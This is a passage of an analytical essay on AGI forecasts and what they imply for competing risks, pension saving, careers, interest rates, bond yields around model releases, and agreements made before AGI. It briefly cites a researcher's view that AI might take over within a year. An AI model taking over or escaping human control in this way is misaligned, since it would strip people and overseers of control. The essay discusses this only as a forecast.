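The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has changed its forecasts sharply. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) predicted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland's median date was January 2030, Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland also gave a 10 percent chance that this would not happen until after October 2070.

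Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought AI would probably replace human AI researchers during 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 someone would have AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is roughly what Shlegeris meant by AGI. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November had been less than 4 percent.

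Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also reported that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within six to 12 months. At Stanford in 2020, Shlegeris had said that Christiano expected smooth curves and thought the world economy would probably double over four years before it ever doubled in one.

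Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives good reasons for caution. METR's evidence is about AI doing AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that this research will go fast, but think progress in other fields will wait on data that is slow to collect, which METR's evidence doesn't address. Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps researchers. OpenAI's median researcher would give up about 30 percent of the team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, rather than go back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that AI therefore makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, whereas his earlier explanation of Anthropic's progress needed a factor of seven. The comparison probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but the gap is still large.

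Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI safety researcher, expected AGI much later. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put the chance of AGI within the next 10 to 15 years at 3 to 10 percent and his median at about 2075. He thought people still lacked some of the necessary ideas, and that adding researchers would barely speed up the search because insights often depend on earlier ones.

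He dismissed the claim that nothing now stands in the way of AGI, arguing that failing to see an obstacle doesn't show that something will work, any more than it shows that a bridge will hold weight. He also thought people were misreading language models. When a person talks sensibly about an area of mathematics, we can infer that they understand it and could apply it somewhere new. He argued that this inference fails for language models because their concepts don't grow to fit new problems.

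AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't fit that description well, since AI has now settled famous problems whose answers couldn't have been in any training data. But he also warned that AI would look best on tasks with clear scores, and proofs have the clearest scores. His 2075 median now looks too late, but his point about tasks that are hard to score is still a reason to doubt 2027.

### What the dates do to the race

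The disagreement about timing matters more than any disagreement about rivals. The table shows AGI's chance of coming first, based on this report's own conversion of each forecast to a constant hazard rate. In one column, the rivals' combined rate is 1 percent a year. In the other it is 3 percent, which would be about right for someone who accepted David Gross's 2 percent for nuclear war and added 1 percent for everything else.

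| Forecast | AGI's rate per year | AGI first, rivals at 1 percent | AGI first, rivals at 3 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benson-Tilsen, median 2075 | 1.3 percent | 57 percent | 31 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 40 percent by 2050 | 2.1 percent | 68 percent | 41 percent |
| Metaculus, median 2030 | 16 percent | 94 percent | 84 percent |
| Lifland and colleagues, 35 percent before 2028 | 38 percent | 97 percent | 93 percent |

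Someone who expects AGI around 2030 can mostly ignore arguments about the exact risk of war, because there is little time for a war to happen first. Someone who agrees with the panel of experts would have to settle those arguments to know whether AGI is the event most likely to come first.

A constant rate fits these forecasts only roughly, since most of the forecasters expect the rate to rise and then fall. The forecasts also differ in how they account for other events. Benson-Tilsen's median is late partly because he allowed for the collapse of civilisation, so adjusting his forecast for rival events counts some of them twice. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They predict how soon people could build AGI if they kept trying, so an estimate of when it will actually arrive also has to include the chance that they stop.

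### Why AGI might matter most even if it isn't first

AGI could lead to the other technologies. In 1998, Nick Bostrom expected advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, to follow soon after superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues more broadly that AI systems doing research could drive a century of technological progress in under ten years, because their number could keep growing far faster than the number of human researchers.

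To illustrate this, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. At that speed, the first atomic bomb test would have come about eight months after the discovery of nuclear fission, instead of six and a half years, leaving governments those eight months to decide what to do about nuclear weapons.

Suppose AGI arrives in 2035, when brain emulation is still 13 years away at the normal pace of research. If all research then runs ten times faster, emulation arrives about 16 months later. If half of the remaining work can't speed up, for instance because chemicals take time to soak into tissue, emulation takes a little over seven years. Either way, someone who had planned for emulation in 2048 would be wrong about the date, and probably also about what the world would be like when it arrived.

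MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the new technologies to include weapons of mass destruction and tools that help autocrats keep power. Both are on Shlegeris's list of rivals, so AGI might make those rivals much more dangerous. If AGI has a hazard rate of 3 percent a year, and a catastrophic pandemic has a rate of 0.3 percent before AGI and 3 percent after it, the chance of such a pandemic within 30 years is about 28 percent, compared with 9 percent without AGI. AGI comes first in about four-fifths of the cases where the pandemic happens. Someone who cared only about pandemics would then have a strong reason to work on what happens when AGI arrives.

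These rates are invented, and AGI could lower the risk of a pandemic instead of raising it. It might design vaccines in days and detect outbreaks early. If it removed the risk completely, the 30-year chance of a pandemic would fall to about 6 percent. This too would make AGI the event to work on, as long as people could influence whether it raised or lowered the risk.

Barnett noted in 2020 that compressed progress complicates safety research. If AI does decades' worth of thinking in a few years, AGI could arrive soon even though many ideas still separate it from today's systems. Safety research done now would have to remain useful through all of those changes. Someone who argues that AGI matters most because it speeds everything up should therefore be less confident that today's work will still apply.

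### How other events could delay AGI

Shlegeris told the audience member who asked about nuclear war why he thought one was unlikely, but he didn't address the questioner's other point, which was how a war would affect AI. A war that destroyed the cities where AI researchers live might delay AGI by decades, which could push it past his 50-year limit. The surviving researchers might also have more urgent things to do.

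Even a much smaller, non-nuclear war over Taiwan could delay AI, because factories there make most of the world's most advanced chips.

Expecting one of these events can also make another more likely. A government that thinks a rival is about to build AGI, and expects to be at the rival's mercy afterwards, has a reason to strike first. If the risk of nuclear war were normally 0.3 percent a year but rose to 3 percent a year for the last five years before AGI, the chance of a war in those five years would be about 14 percent instead of under 2 percent. Anyone who estimates the risk of war from quiet decades and compares it with a forecast of imminent AGI would miss this increase.

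The formula for competing risks still works when the rates move together. If tension between governments doubled the rate for war and a race between them doubled the rate for AGI, both events would tend to happen sooner, but AGI's chance of coming first would stay the same. That chance changes when one rate moves proportionally more than the other, which a crisis in the last years before AGI could easily cause.

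Governments or companies could also slow AI down on purpose. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align the systems they expect in 2027. A pause would delay AGI and leave more time for other transformative events to happen first. It could still be justified, since the extra years might reduce the risk from AGI by more than they add to other risks. But the case for a 20-year pause would depend partly on the chance of a war or a pandemic during those years.

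### How low the chance would have to fall

Even if AGI were certain to come first, it might not be the best thing for a particular person to work on. At the end of his talk, Shlegeris gave a probability for each of the five claims behind his work and multiplied them:

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 14 percent

The 0.60 is his probability that AGI is coming soon and will be the next big deal. Raising it to 1 would lift the total only to 23 percent, so most of his doubt was about whether his research would do any good.

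A commenter, Khorton, asked how low the 70 percent chance of AGI within 50 years would have to fall before Shlegeris would say that the field had enough people. Shlegeris didn't give a number, saying that he didn't know how large the field should be and that this was presumably a matter of degree. He added that AI safety had many more people than five years earlier, so someone who was especially good at other useful work should consider that work more seriously.

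In a separate exchange, Barnett said he was sceptical that AGI would come soon. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, answered that an argument about timing alone would change his own mind only if it lowered the chance of transformative AI within 50 years to below about 10 percent. Barnett said this made sense, but that even if the chance were only 2 percent, he would want perhaps 20 or 30 people working on it if he were in charge of effective altruism's resources.

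Shah's and Barnett's numbers don't conflict, because Shah was describing when he would stop believing one step of an argument, and Barnett was describing how to divide up a whole movement.

A simple model shows how Barnett's answer fits with Shlegeris's. Suppose that each doubling of a field adds the same amount of progress. One more person then adds an amount proportional to

p × V / n

where p is the chance that the event happens in time, V is how much is at stake and n is the number of people already working on it. A movement gets the most from its people when this figure is the same for every cause, so the right size for a field is proportional to p. A chance of 70 percent is 35 times as large as a chance of 2 percent. If 20 to 30 people are right at 2 percent, then 700 to 1,050 are right at 70 percent, and there is no probability at which the number suddenly drops to zero.

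In this model, the event most likely to come first isn't always the best one for the next person to work on. If AGI is seven times as likely as a catastrophic pandemic and the stakes are equal, but ten times as many people already work on AGI, a newcomer does more good by working on pandemics.

Benson-Tilsen worried that people make this mistake even when their forecasts are right. If every funder agrees that AGI is probably close and each funds only its top few projects, all the money goes to projects that would help within ten years. A project that would help only after 30 years gets nothing, although AGI might easily take that long. He thought nobody would solve alignment in time if AGI came within five years, so people who couldn't help in that case should work on something that would help in 20 or 50 years.

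One of his suggestions was to make people more intelligent, so that they could solve the problems that today's researchers can't. If that worked, he argued, having such people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year. Human enhancement would then be a way to prepare for AGI as well as a transformative event in its own right. But genetically enhanced children would need about twenty years to grow up, which is far too long if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030. On the experts' forecast, a child born in 2035 would start work at about the time the chance of AGI having arrived reached 50%.

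Very early AGI dates create a similar problem for ordinary safety research, because they make AGI more likely to be the next big deal but leave less time to do anything about it. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

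## Savings, careers and investment

A pension is one of the longest plans ordinary people make. Someone who is 30 in 2026 will spend this year's contribution in the 2060s, and the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute think AGI will probably arrive before then. If Shlegeris's test is right, that person has to decide whether to contribute at all.

### The case against a pension

*Rational retirement plans*, a forum post, predicts superintelligence within 20 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies and the savings are wasted, and if it goes well, technology makes everything so cheap that perhaps a dollar a month buys all a person needs. The post concludes that saving for more than 20 years ahead brings almost no benefit, and advises people to plan only for the next 20.

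Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects AI and robots to end scarcity, and he bases his advice on that good outcome alone. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast in January that people should not worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "It won't matter".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace (2023) that he wasn't paying into his 401(k), the retirement account that many American employers offer. He thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial, and he wanted to be able to reach his money if AI led to a war or some other disaster. Savers usually pay a penalty for withdrawing from a 401(k) early. Unlike Musk, who thinks people won't need savings, Hendrycks thought he might need his before retirement, which is a reason to keep them in a more accessible account.

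*Rational retirement plans* infers that money will become worthless because goods will become cheap, and this is its weakest step. If prices collapse, each dollar buys more, and an extra dollar is useless only to someone who already has everything they want. The paper claims that happiness stops rising with income at about $200,000 a year. A commenter replied that the relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of happiness and there is no ceiling.

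A formula makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a saved dollar grows to R dollars after inflation, and the saver will be G times as rich as she is today even without her savings. Compared with a dollar spent today, the saved dollar is worth

R / G^γ

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal as people get richer. The commenter's logarithmic case is γ = 1.

Suppose AGI makes everyone 100 times richer and investments also grow a hundredfold. The value of saving a dollar then depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money becomes less useful as people get richer. A saved dollar is worth as much as one spent today if γ is 1, but only a hundredth as much if γ is 2. So even if Musk is right about abundance, he could be wrong about saving.

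If AGI takes the saver's job and halves her income while investments grow tenfold, a dollar saved today will be worth 20 times as much to her as one spent today when γ is 1, and 40 times as much when γ is 2. Whether saving makes sense depends heavily on who receives the new wealth.

### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI gave its own investors a similar warning. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reports that, when SoftBank led a funding round valuing the company at $300 billion, OpenAI cautioned on its website that money's role after AGI was hard to predict. It also told investors that they could lose everything they put in, and advised them to think of the investment as something like a donation. Members of a related company, Aestas, LLC (2023), signed an agreement stating that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

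OpenAI warned only that nobody could be sure what role money would play, which was milder than NDTV's headline. Investors who took the warning seriously evidently expected a return high enough to make up for the risk.

The warning no longer appears in OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes how the company has worked since October 2025. All shareholders now own the same ordinary stock. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also holds a warrant that will give it extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6 percent a year. The warrant can be worth something in 2040 only if share prices still exist and are still meaningful then, and many forecasters expect AGI long before that.

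Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public contains an even starker warning. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Lawyers list every risk they can think of in such filings so that investors can't later sue over one that was left out. These warnings are therefore weak evidence of what the companies expect, and stronger evidence that their lawyers no longer consider the possibility too far-fetched to mention.

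### Who gains if labour loses its value

The opposite view is that capital, meaning factories, data centres and the money to buy them, will matter more than ever after AGI. Today a rich person often can't buy results because the right people are scarce, hard to recognise and busy with their own projects. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. If AI could do the engineers' work, anyone with enough computing power could run as many copies of the best engineer as they liked.

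People without capital would lose their main source of power, which is that others need their work. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has a practical reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI ran the economy and the army, the government would no longer have that reason, and citizens would depend on its kindness. People who were rich when AGI arrived might then stay ahead for good, since nobody could overtake them by being more talented.

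This is mainly a warning about a society without social mobility, and a government could respond with taxes and democratic safeguards. But it also has an implication for savers, which *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) makes explicit. In the paper's model, the amount of AI labour a household receives depends on its wealth, so households that expect AGI change how much they save before it arrives to compete for a share of that labour.

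People who advise against saving have several replies:

- The economy after AGI might not use money much, for instance if a government or a single AI system planned production.
- Wealth from before AGI might not carry over. A war could destroy it, a government could redistribute it, or the people who control AGI could reward their friends.
- Most people's private wants might be cheap to satisfy. Someone who gives up a nice house today so that she can own a whole planet instead of half of one has probably made a bad trade.

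The last reply is the strongest, because it applies even if property rights survive intact. It would fail for anyone who could buy something that never loses its appeal, such as more years of life. It could also fail in the first years after AGI. One commenter under *Rational retirement plans* imagined a company that used superintelligent AI to cure most diseases and sorted its waiting list partly by wealth. In that case, savings might keep someone alive during the few years before treatment became widely available.

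People who want to use their money to help others can give it now or save it to give after AGI. Suppose that another $10 billion of AI safety work would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. A million dollars would then lower it by one in a million. The same million is about two billionths of the world's wealth, which is perhaps $500 trillion. Even if patient investing and a shortage of like-minded donors multiplied its later influence by ten, it would have only as much influence as one fifty-millionth of the world's wealth. On these very rough numbers, giving now does about 50 times as much good as saving.

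### A saver with three possible futures

These arguments are mostly about the surviving share, the fraction of the savings' value that remains after AGI. An example shows why it matters more than the date. A woman of 35 can spend some money now or save it for 30 years, with three possible outcomes:

- AGI doesn't arrive in time. A saved dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her as one spent today, because the growth of her investments outweighs the fact that she will be somewhat richer anyway.
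- AGI arrives and her savings are worthless.
- AGI arrives and a saved dollar is worth x times as much as one spent today.

Saving beats spending if

1.5 × P(no AGI) + x × P(AGI and savings keep their value) > 1

The table shows how large x has to be. The 88 percent chance of AGI comes from a hazard rate of 7 percent a year.

| Chance of AGI within 30 years | Savings keep their value in half of AGI cases | Savings keep their value in a tenth of AGI cases |
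| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| 88 percent | 1.9 | 9.3 |

A big change in forecast, from the first row to the second, raises the required x by about 40 percent, while moving from the first column to the second raises it fivefold. Two savers who agree about when AGI will come can therefore reasonably make opposite decisions, and someone who spends months refining her timeline might use that time better by thinking about property law.

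Few people have good grounds for confidence about the surviving share, so most should hedge. Suppose the same woman has $100 to divide between today and retirement, will have no other income when she retires, and values money logarithmically. If p is the chance that savings will be of any use to her, she should save

100p / (1 + p)

dollars. She would save $50 if she were sure of needing the money, $33 if the chance were even, and $9 if it were one in ten. The size of the return drops out of the formula, because a higher return makes each saved dollar grow more but also means she needs fewer of them. A state pension would justify saving less, possibly nothing if p were very low.

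Most of the commenters under *Rational retirement plans* reached a similar view without using algebra. They pointed out that growing old with no savings is miserable, and that money saved for 2060 can be spent in 2030 if something changes. A person with savings could leave her job to work on AI safety for a few years, or take her time finding a new career after AI replaced her.

Many American employers also add to what their staff put into a 401(k). If an employer adds 50 cents to each dollar, a worker who withdraws the money early has $1.35 left after the 10 percent penalty, before the income tax she would have owed on her wages anyway. She gains even if she is certain that AGI will arrive in five years, as long as the employer's share is hers to keep. Hendrycks's preference for money he can reach makes more sense for savings beyond the amount her employer matches.

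### Careers and choices that are hard to undo

Shlegeris's 2023 career plan was also a hedge. In *A freshman year during the AI midgame*, he allowed four years for the current phase of AI, which he called the midgame, although his median estimate was longer. He allowed three years for the endgame, when AI companies would know they were building transformative systems, which is about as long as he expected it to last.

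He compared the first of the four years to the first year of an American degree, in which each month is about 2 percent of the whole. He planned to spend about 70 percent of his effort on current research and 20 percent on learning things with no immediate use. He would also do a little work on the endgame, such as asking people at AI companies whether his vague ideas for it were sane. He was unsure whether his organisation, Redwood Research, should still exist by then.

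The four years end in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers. If they are wrong, he will have lost little by planning for a short midgame, because he would still have his skills and colleagues and could carry on.

A commenter who worked in animal advocacy wondered what the same dates would mean for that field. Campaigns for cage-free eggs, and many attempts to change the law, can take 15 to 20 years to produce results. If AI will make the world unrecognisable by then, advocates might do better to help as many animals as they can in the next seven years. Another commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion. If people survive AGI and settle other planets, taking factory farming with them would be terrible, so advocates should use the time they have to make that less likely.

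Shlegeris's test permits both strategies because advocates would do all the work before AGI. It counts against a campaign for a law that inspectors would have to enforce in 2045. The second commenter's strategy could achieve far more but depends on a guess about what will influence people, or AI systems, after AGI. The commenter suggested speeding up the development of meat substitutes and polling the public on the ethics of eating meat, among other ideas, but was unsure about them and thought they could even turn out to be bad.

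The cost of long training is easier to measure. Suppose an 18-year-old can start work now or spend eleven years training as a doctor, and would retire at 65 either way. With 3 percent interest and no AGI, she would have to earn about 1.6 times the other salary as a doctor to come out ahead, ignoring tuition fees. If AGI would end both careers and has a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, she would have to earn 1.9 times as much. If that chance is 7 percent, the multiple rises to 3.1, and she is more likely than not never to practise.

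But AGI might not end both careers at once. Medicine, like nursing, takes more than good reasoning, so a doctor might keep her job for years after an office worker of the same age had lost his. If that is likely enough, the longer training could be the safer choice. A student can also reduce the risk by choosing a course that gives her something useful before it ends. For example, a doctoral student who can leave after two years with a master's degree risks much less than one who gets nothing until the sixth year.

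The harm from being wrong should count for more when a choice is hard to reverse. Some people who expect AGI within a decade advise spending more on experiences now, such as a family trip to Italy, because they think money will matter less later. Critics reply that the money, if invested, could multiply a thousandfold. But a family that spends $7,500 on the trip and finds that AGI isn't coming can save that amount again in a year or two.

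The same people sometimes advise women not to rush into having children, because they expect fertility medicine in the 2030s to make childbearing in one's forties routine. That is a much riskier bet. Scientists have yet to make healthy human eggs from other cells, and a woman who waits for them may find at 45 that they are still unavailable and that she can no longer conceive with her own. Freezing her eggs would reduce the risk but not remove it. By contrast, a person with a serious illness who thinks a cure might come within 20 years has more reason to avoid a dangerous treatment now, since she can still choose a treatment later if she survives.

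### Why AGI should raise interest rates

Bond prices combine the judgments of many people with money at stake, so they are less affected by one saver's mistakes or eccentricities. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, could show whether investors expect AGI. They reason that people have less reason to save if they expect either extinction or enormous wealth. Lenders would then demand more interest and borrowers would be willing to pay it, so either expectation should raise rates.

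The standard formula is

real interest rate = δ + m + γg

where δ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance that everyone dies, g is the growth rate of what people consume, and γ again measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal. With δ at 1 percent, g at 2 percent, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. A 5 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year would raise it to 31 percent. The model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* gives a similar figure, about 35 percent, for the world after AGI.

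Long-term interest rates should rise years before growth does, because they are roughly an average of the short-term rates that people expect. If investors were sure that growth would jump from 2 to 30 percent in 15 years' time, the 30-year real rate would already be about 17 percent.

Chow and his colleagues compared countries and found that long-term real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth (described in Björkegren 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses current rates as evidence against AGI. In May 2023 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 percent, which in the formula implies little chance of either extinction or explosive growth. This is decent evidence that investors weren't expecting AGI, but it supports a forecast only if investors were good judges of AI. AI has since progressed faster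 than most groups of forecasters predicted.

Anyone who disagrees with the market about interest rates can act on that view. A person who thinks the real rate should be 8 percent will see a 30-year mortgage at 3 percent as a bargain, because she expects that by the time many of the repayments are due, either money will be plentiful or everyone will be dead. But she could lose her job to AI while the bank and the courts still worked as usual. The bank would then take her house, so the bet is safe only if she also has savings.

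### Bond yields around model releases

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at today's price, so yields rise when prices fall. The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examined US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the theory, yields would rise if the releases made AGI look closer. They fell, most of all on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. MIT Sloan counts 15 release dates from five companies, but mistakenly reports that bond prices, rather than yields, fell.

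Björkegren puts the total effect at 1.5 percentage points, or about a tenth of a point per release, at a time when long-term Treasury yields averaged around 4.25 percent. In a simple model, that would mean the releases lowered either the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by 3 percentage points in total or expected growth by 0.6 to 3 points.

These figures are hard to believe. For the yearly chance to fall by 3 points, it must have started at 3 percent or higher, unless other news kept pushing it up between releases. But the whole 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent in May 2023. Forecasters were also moving their AGI dates closer around the same releases, so investors would have had to draw the opposite conclusion.

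A July 2026 revision strengthens the finding and makes it more puzzling. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied 30 releases from four leading companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell again, mainly around releases that a crowd of forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI. Andrews and Farboodi now suggest that investors may take transformative AI seriously, which would mean that the theory's prediction about which way yields move is wrong or incomplete.

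Fear of losing out may be the missing factor. Suppose a worker thinks AI is equally likely to triple her income or to halve it. On average she expects to be 75 percent richer. But if γ is 2, an extra dollar would be worth a ninth as much to her as today in the good case and four times as much in the bad one, which averages to about twice as much. As in the argument about capital after AGI, she should therefore save more, and if enough people do the same, yields fall.

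PIMCO, a large bond investor, favours this kind of explanation and adds that faster growth would improve the government's finances, which could make its bonds more attractive. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung and James Paron also question whether falling yields mean that investors have become gloomier about growth. Better government finances don't directly explain why corporate bond yields fell too, although corporate yields tend to follow government yields.

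Björkegren's own results cast doubt on all of these explanations. He studied 47 releases, 24 of closed models and 23 of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Together, the releases had roughly no effect. If investors were reacting to AI progress itself, both kinds of release should have moved yields in the same direction.

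Investors might think that closed models will enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains, or that open models will lead more firms to borrow and build their own systems. Björkegren also acknowledges that the release dates may have coincided with other news. He followed each of 47 releases for 31 trading days, which adds up to about twice as many days as the period contained, so he had to assume that overlapping effects add together in order to separate them. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi in 2026, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the forecast arrival of AGI closer and those that didn't.

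Investment by technology companies is clearer evidence of high expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. They argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and use the spending to estimate how large a productivity boom the firms must expect.

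An AI boom could repay these companies without being a big deal in Shlegeris's sense. The two years of spending come to about $1.1 trillion. If the owners want a 10 percent return and the equipment wears out in five years, they need roughly $340 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of the American economy. AI could earn that much as a very successful but ordinary product, and most people would still need their pensions.

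## Plans made now for the world after AGI

A saver who is unsure about AGI can keep some money back and decide later how to use it. But some choices can only be made before AGI arrives. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, give many examples in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If they are right, a strict reading of Shlegeris's test would rule out some of the most valuable plans anyone could make today.

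### More than alignment

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which they think is common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, either nobody manages to align AI and humanity loses control for good, or somebody does and the aligned AI solves every remaining problem. The view implies that alignment is the only thing worth working on beforehand.

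They reply that a world with aligned AI could still go badly wrong. If AI packed a century of progress into a decade, people would have to make a century's worth of hard decisions in that decade while thinking at their usual speed. At ten times the pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that if the government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

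Their list of challenges is long, and includes these:

- An armed drone the size of an insect for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar.
- Robots could give a dictator soldiers and officials who never refused an order.
- Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country to build industry in space could outgrow all the others without attacking anybody.
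- Some AI systems might deserve rights. If each copy had a vote, whichever system copied itself fastest would win the elections.

Alignment alone would not solve most of these problems. For example, an AI that does what its owner wants will help an owner who wants to stage a coup.

Most of what MacAskill and Moorhouse propose passes Shlegeris's test because it would happen before AGI, as would Shlegeris's own research. For example, they want governments to spread data centres and chip factories across several democracies, and to let civil servants use the best AI models. They also want AI companies to decide in advance what a model should do if a president's order seems to break the constitution. Proposals that need somebody to act after AGI, such as a promise by the winner of a race to share power with the loser, are harder cases for the test.

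### What can wait for better minds

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some of the later problems can be left to aligned AI. A chemist who searches for new drugs by hand just before AI makes the search easy will help patients only in the years before the AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, because it would probably come late in the process.

Other problems would arise before superintelligence could help. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and any superintelligence built there afterwards would work for them. Some solutions, such as treaties, also take years to negotiate. Presidents and chief executives serve for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will probably have taken their jobs well before then.

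MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that early rules tend to stick. They expected countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and noted that the last important treaty had lasted nearly 60 years. This is one of their weaker arguments. That treaty has lasted partly because hardly anyone could have made money by breaking it. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed in 2026, three years after Russia suspended it over tensions about Ukraine. Rivals tend to keep agreements while both benefit, and fast progress in AI could quickly change who benefits.

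Their best argument is that people will sign some agreements only while they don't know who will win. Suppose the United States and China are equally likely to reach superintelligence first, the winner could take everything, and each government values a share x of the world's resources at √x, so the first tenth is worth much more to it than the last. A guaranteed half is worth 0.71 to each government and an even chance of everything is worth 0.5, so both should agree in advance to share equally. Once one of them has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is still worth 0.71, so it would no longer sign.

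By the same numbers, the winner would want to break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible. They suggest that AI could help, for instance if each side could verify that the other's automated army would obey the treaty. Any such system would have to be working before anyone knew who had won. Without it, the plan depends on a later step that only the winner could take, and the winner would have good reason not to take it.

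This effort would matter much less if the effects of today's choices faded over time, as they usually do. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, MacAskill argued that AGI could make those effects last. Rulers might no longer die of old age, and an AI could enforce a constitution for as long as anyone kept an exact copy of it. If he is right, early choices matter more, but early mistakes could also become permanent, which is a reason both to delay permanent choices and to try to influence them.

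In a discussion of a plan by the AI Futures Project, one commenter argued for leaving most questions about the distant future to "smarter and wiser future people" and answering now only those that affect decisions that can't wait. The commenter compared humanity to a person who is drunk or tired and so shouldn't make important, irreversible decisions about their life. The commenter hoped to use the delay to make people more intelligent. One of the plan's authors replied that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

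The two sides mostly disagree about three probabilities. Let p be the chance that people today would settle a question well, and r the chance that wiser successors would. Let q be the chance that somebody settles it badly, and for good, before the successors get to it. Waiting is better if

(1 − q) × r > p

If p is 50 percent and r is 90 percent, waiting is better as long as q is below 44 percent. The question of who should own distant galaxies can wait, because p is low and q is probably small for now. But q is high for the question of who commands the first robot army, because somebody will command it whether or not anyone has thought about who should.

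People can also act now to make waiting safer. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international ban on sending probes to settle other star systems. The ban would lower q by stopping anyone from taking the stars first, while leaving open who should own them.

### Promises that take effect later

Some plans for the time after AGI are promises that take effect only if a certain event happens. In 2020 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Under their illustrative scale, the company would give away nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of everything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion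 in profits would owe $209 billion.

A company might sign because the promise earns goodwill and costs little today, since such profits are unlikely. If the profits arrived, the company would have a strong reason to break the promise.

The clause includes a concrete later step, the company's payment, but that step relies on fairly few guesses, mainly that the company still reports its profits honestly and that a court can make it pay. Nobody has to know in advance what the money will buy. If one company grew too powerful for any court, people would need the clause most, but it would also be hardest to enforce.

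OpenAI once did something similar by capping how much its investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. People who make a promise about a distant event can drop it long before the event, while they are still free to renegotiate.

The best-known agreement tied to AGI was between OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows it from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a definition that is hard to apply to a contract worth billions of dollars.

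The companies tried to make the condition clearer. According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement said that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Somebody would still have had to forecast profits, because the test was whether the systems *could* earn the money. An ordinary but very successful product might also have passed.

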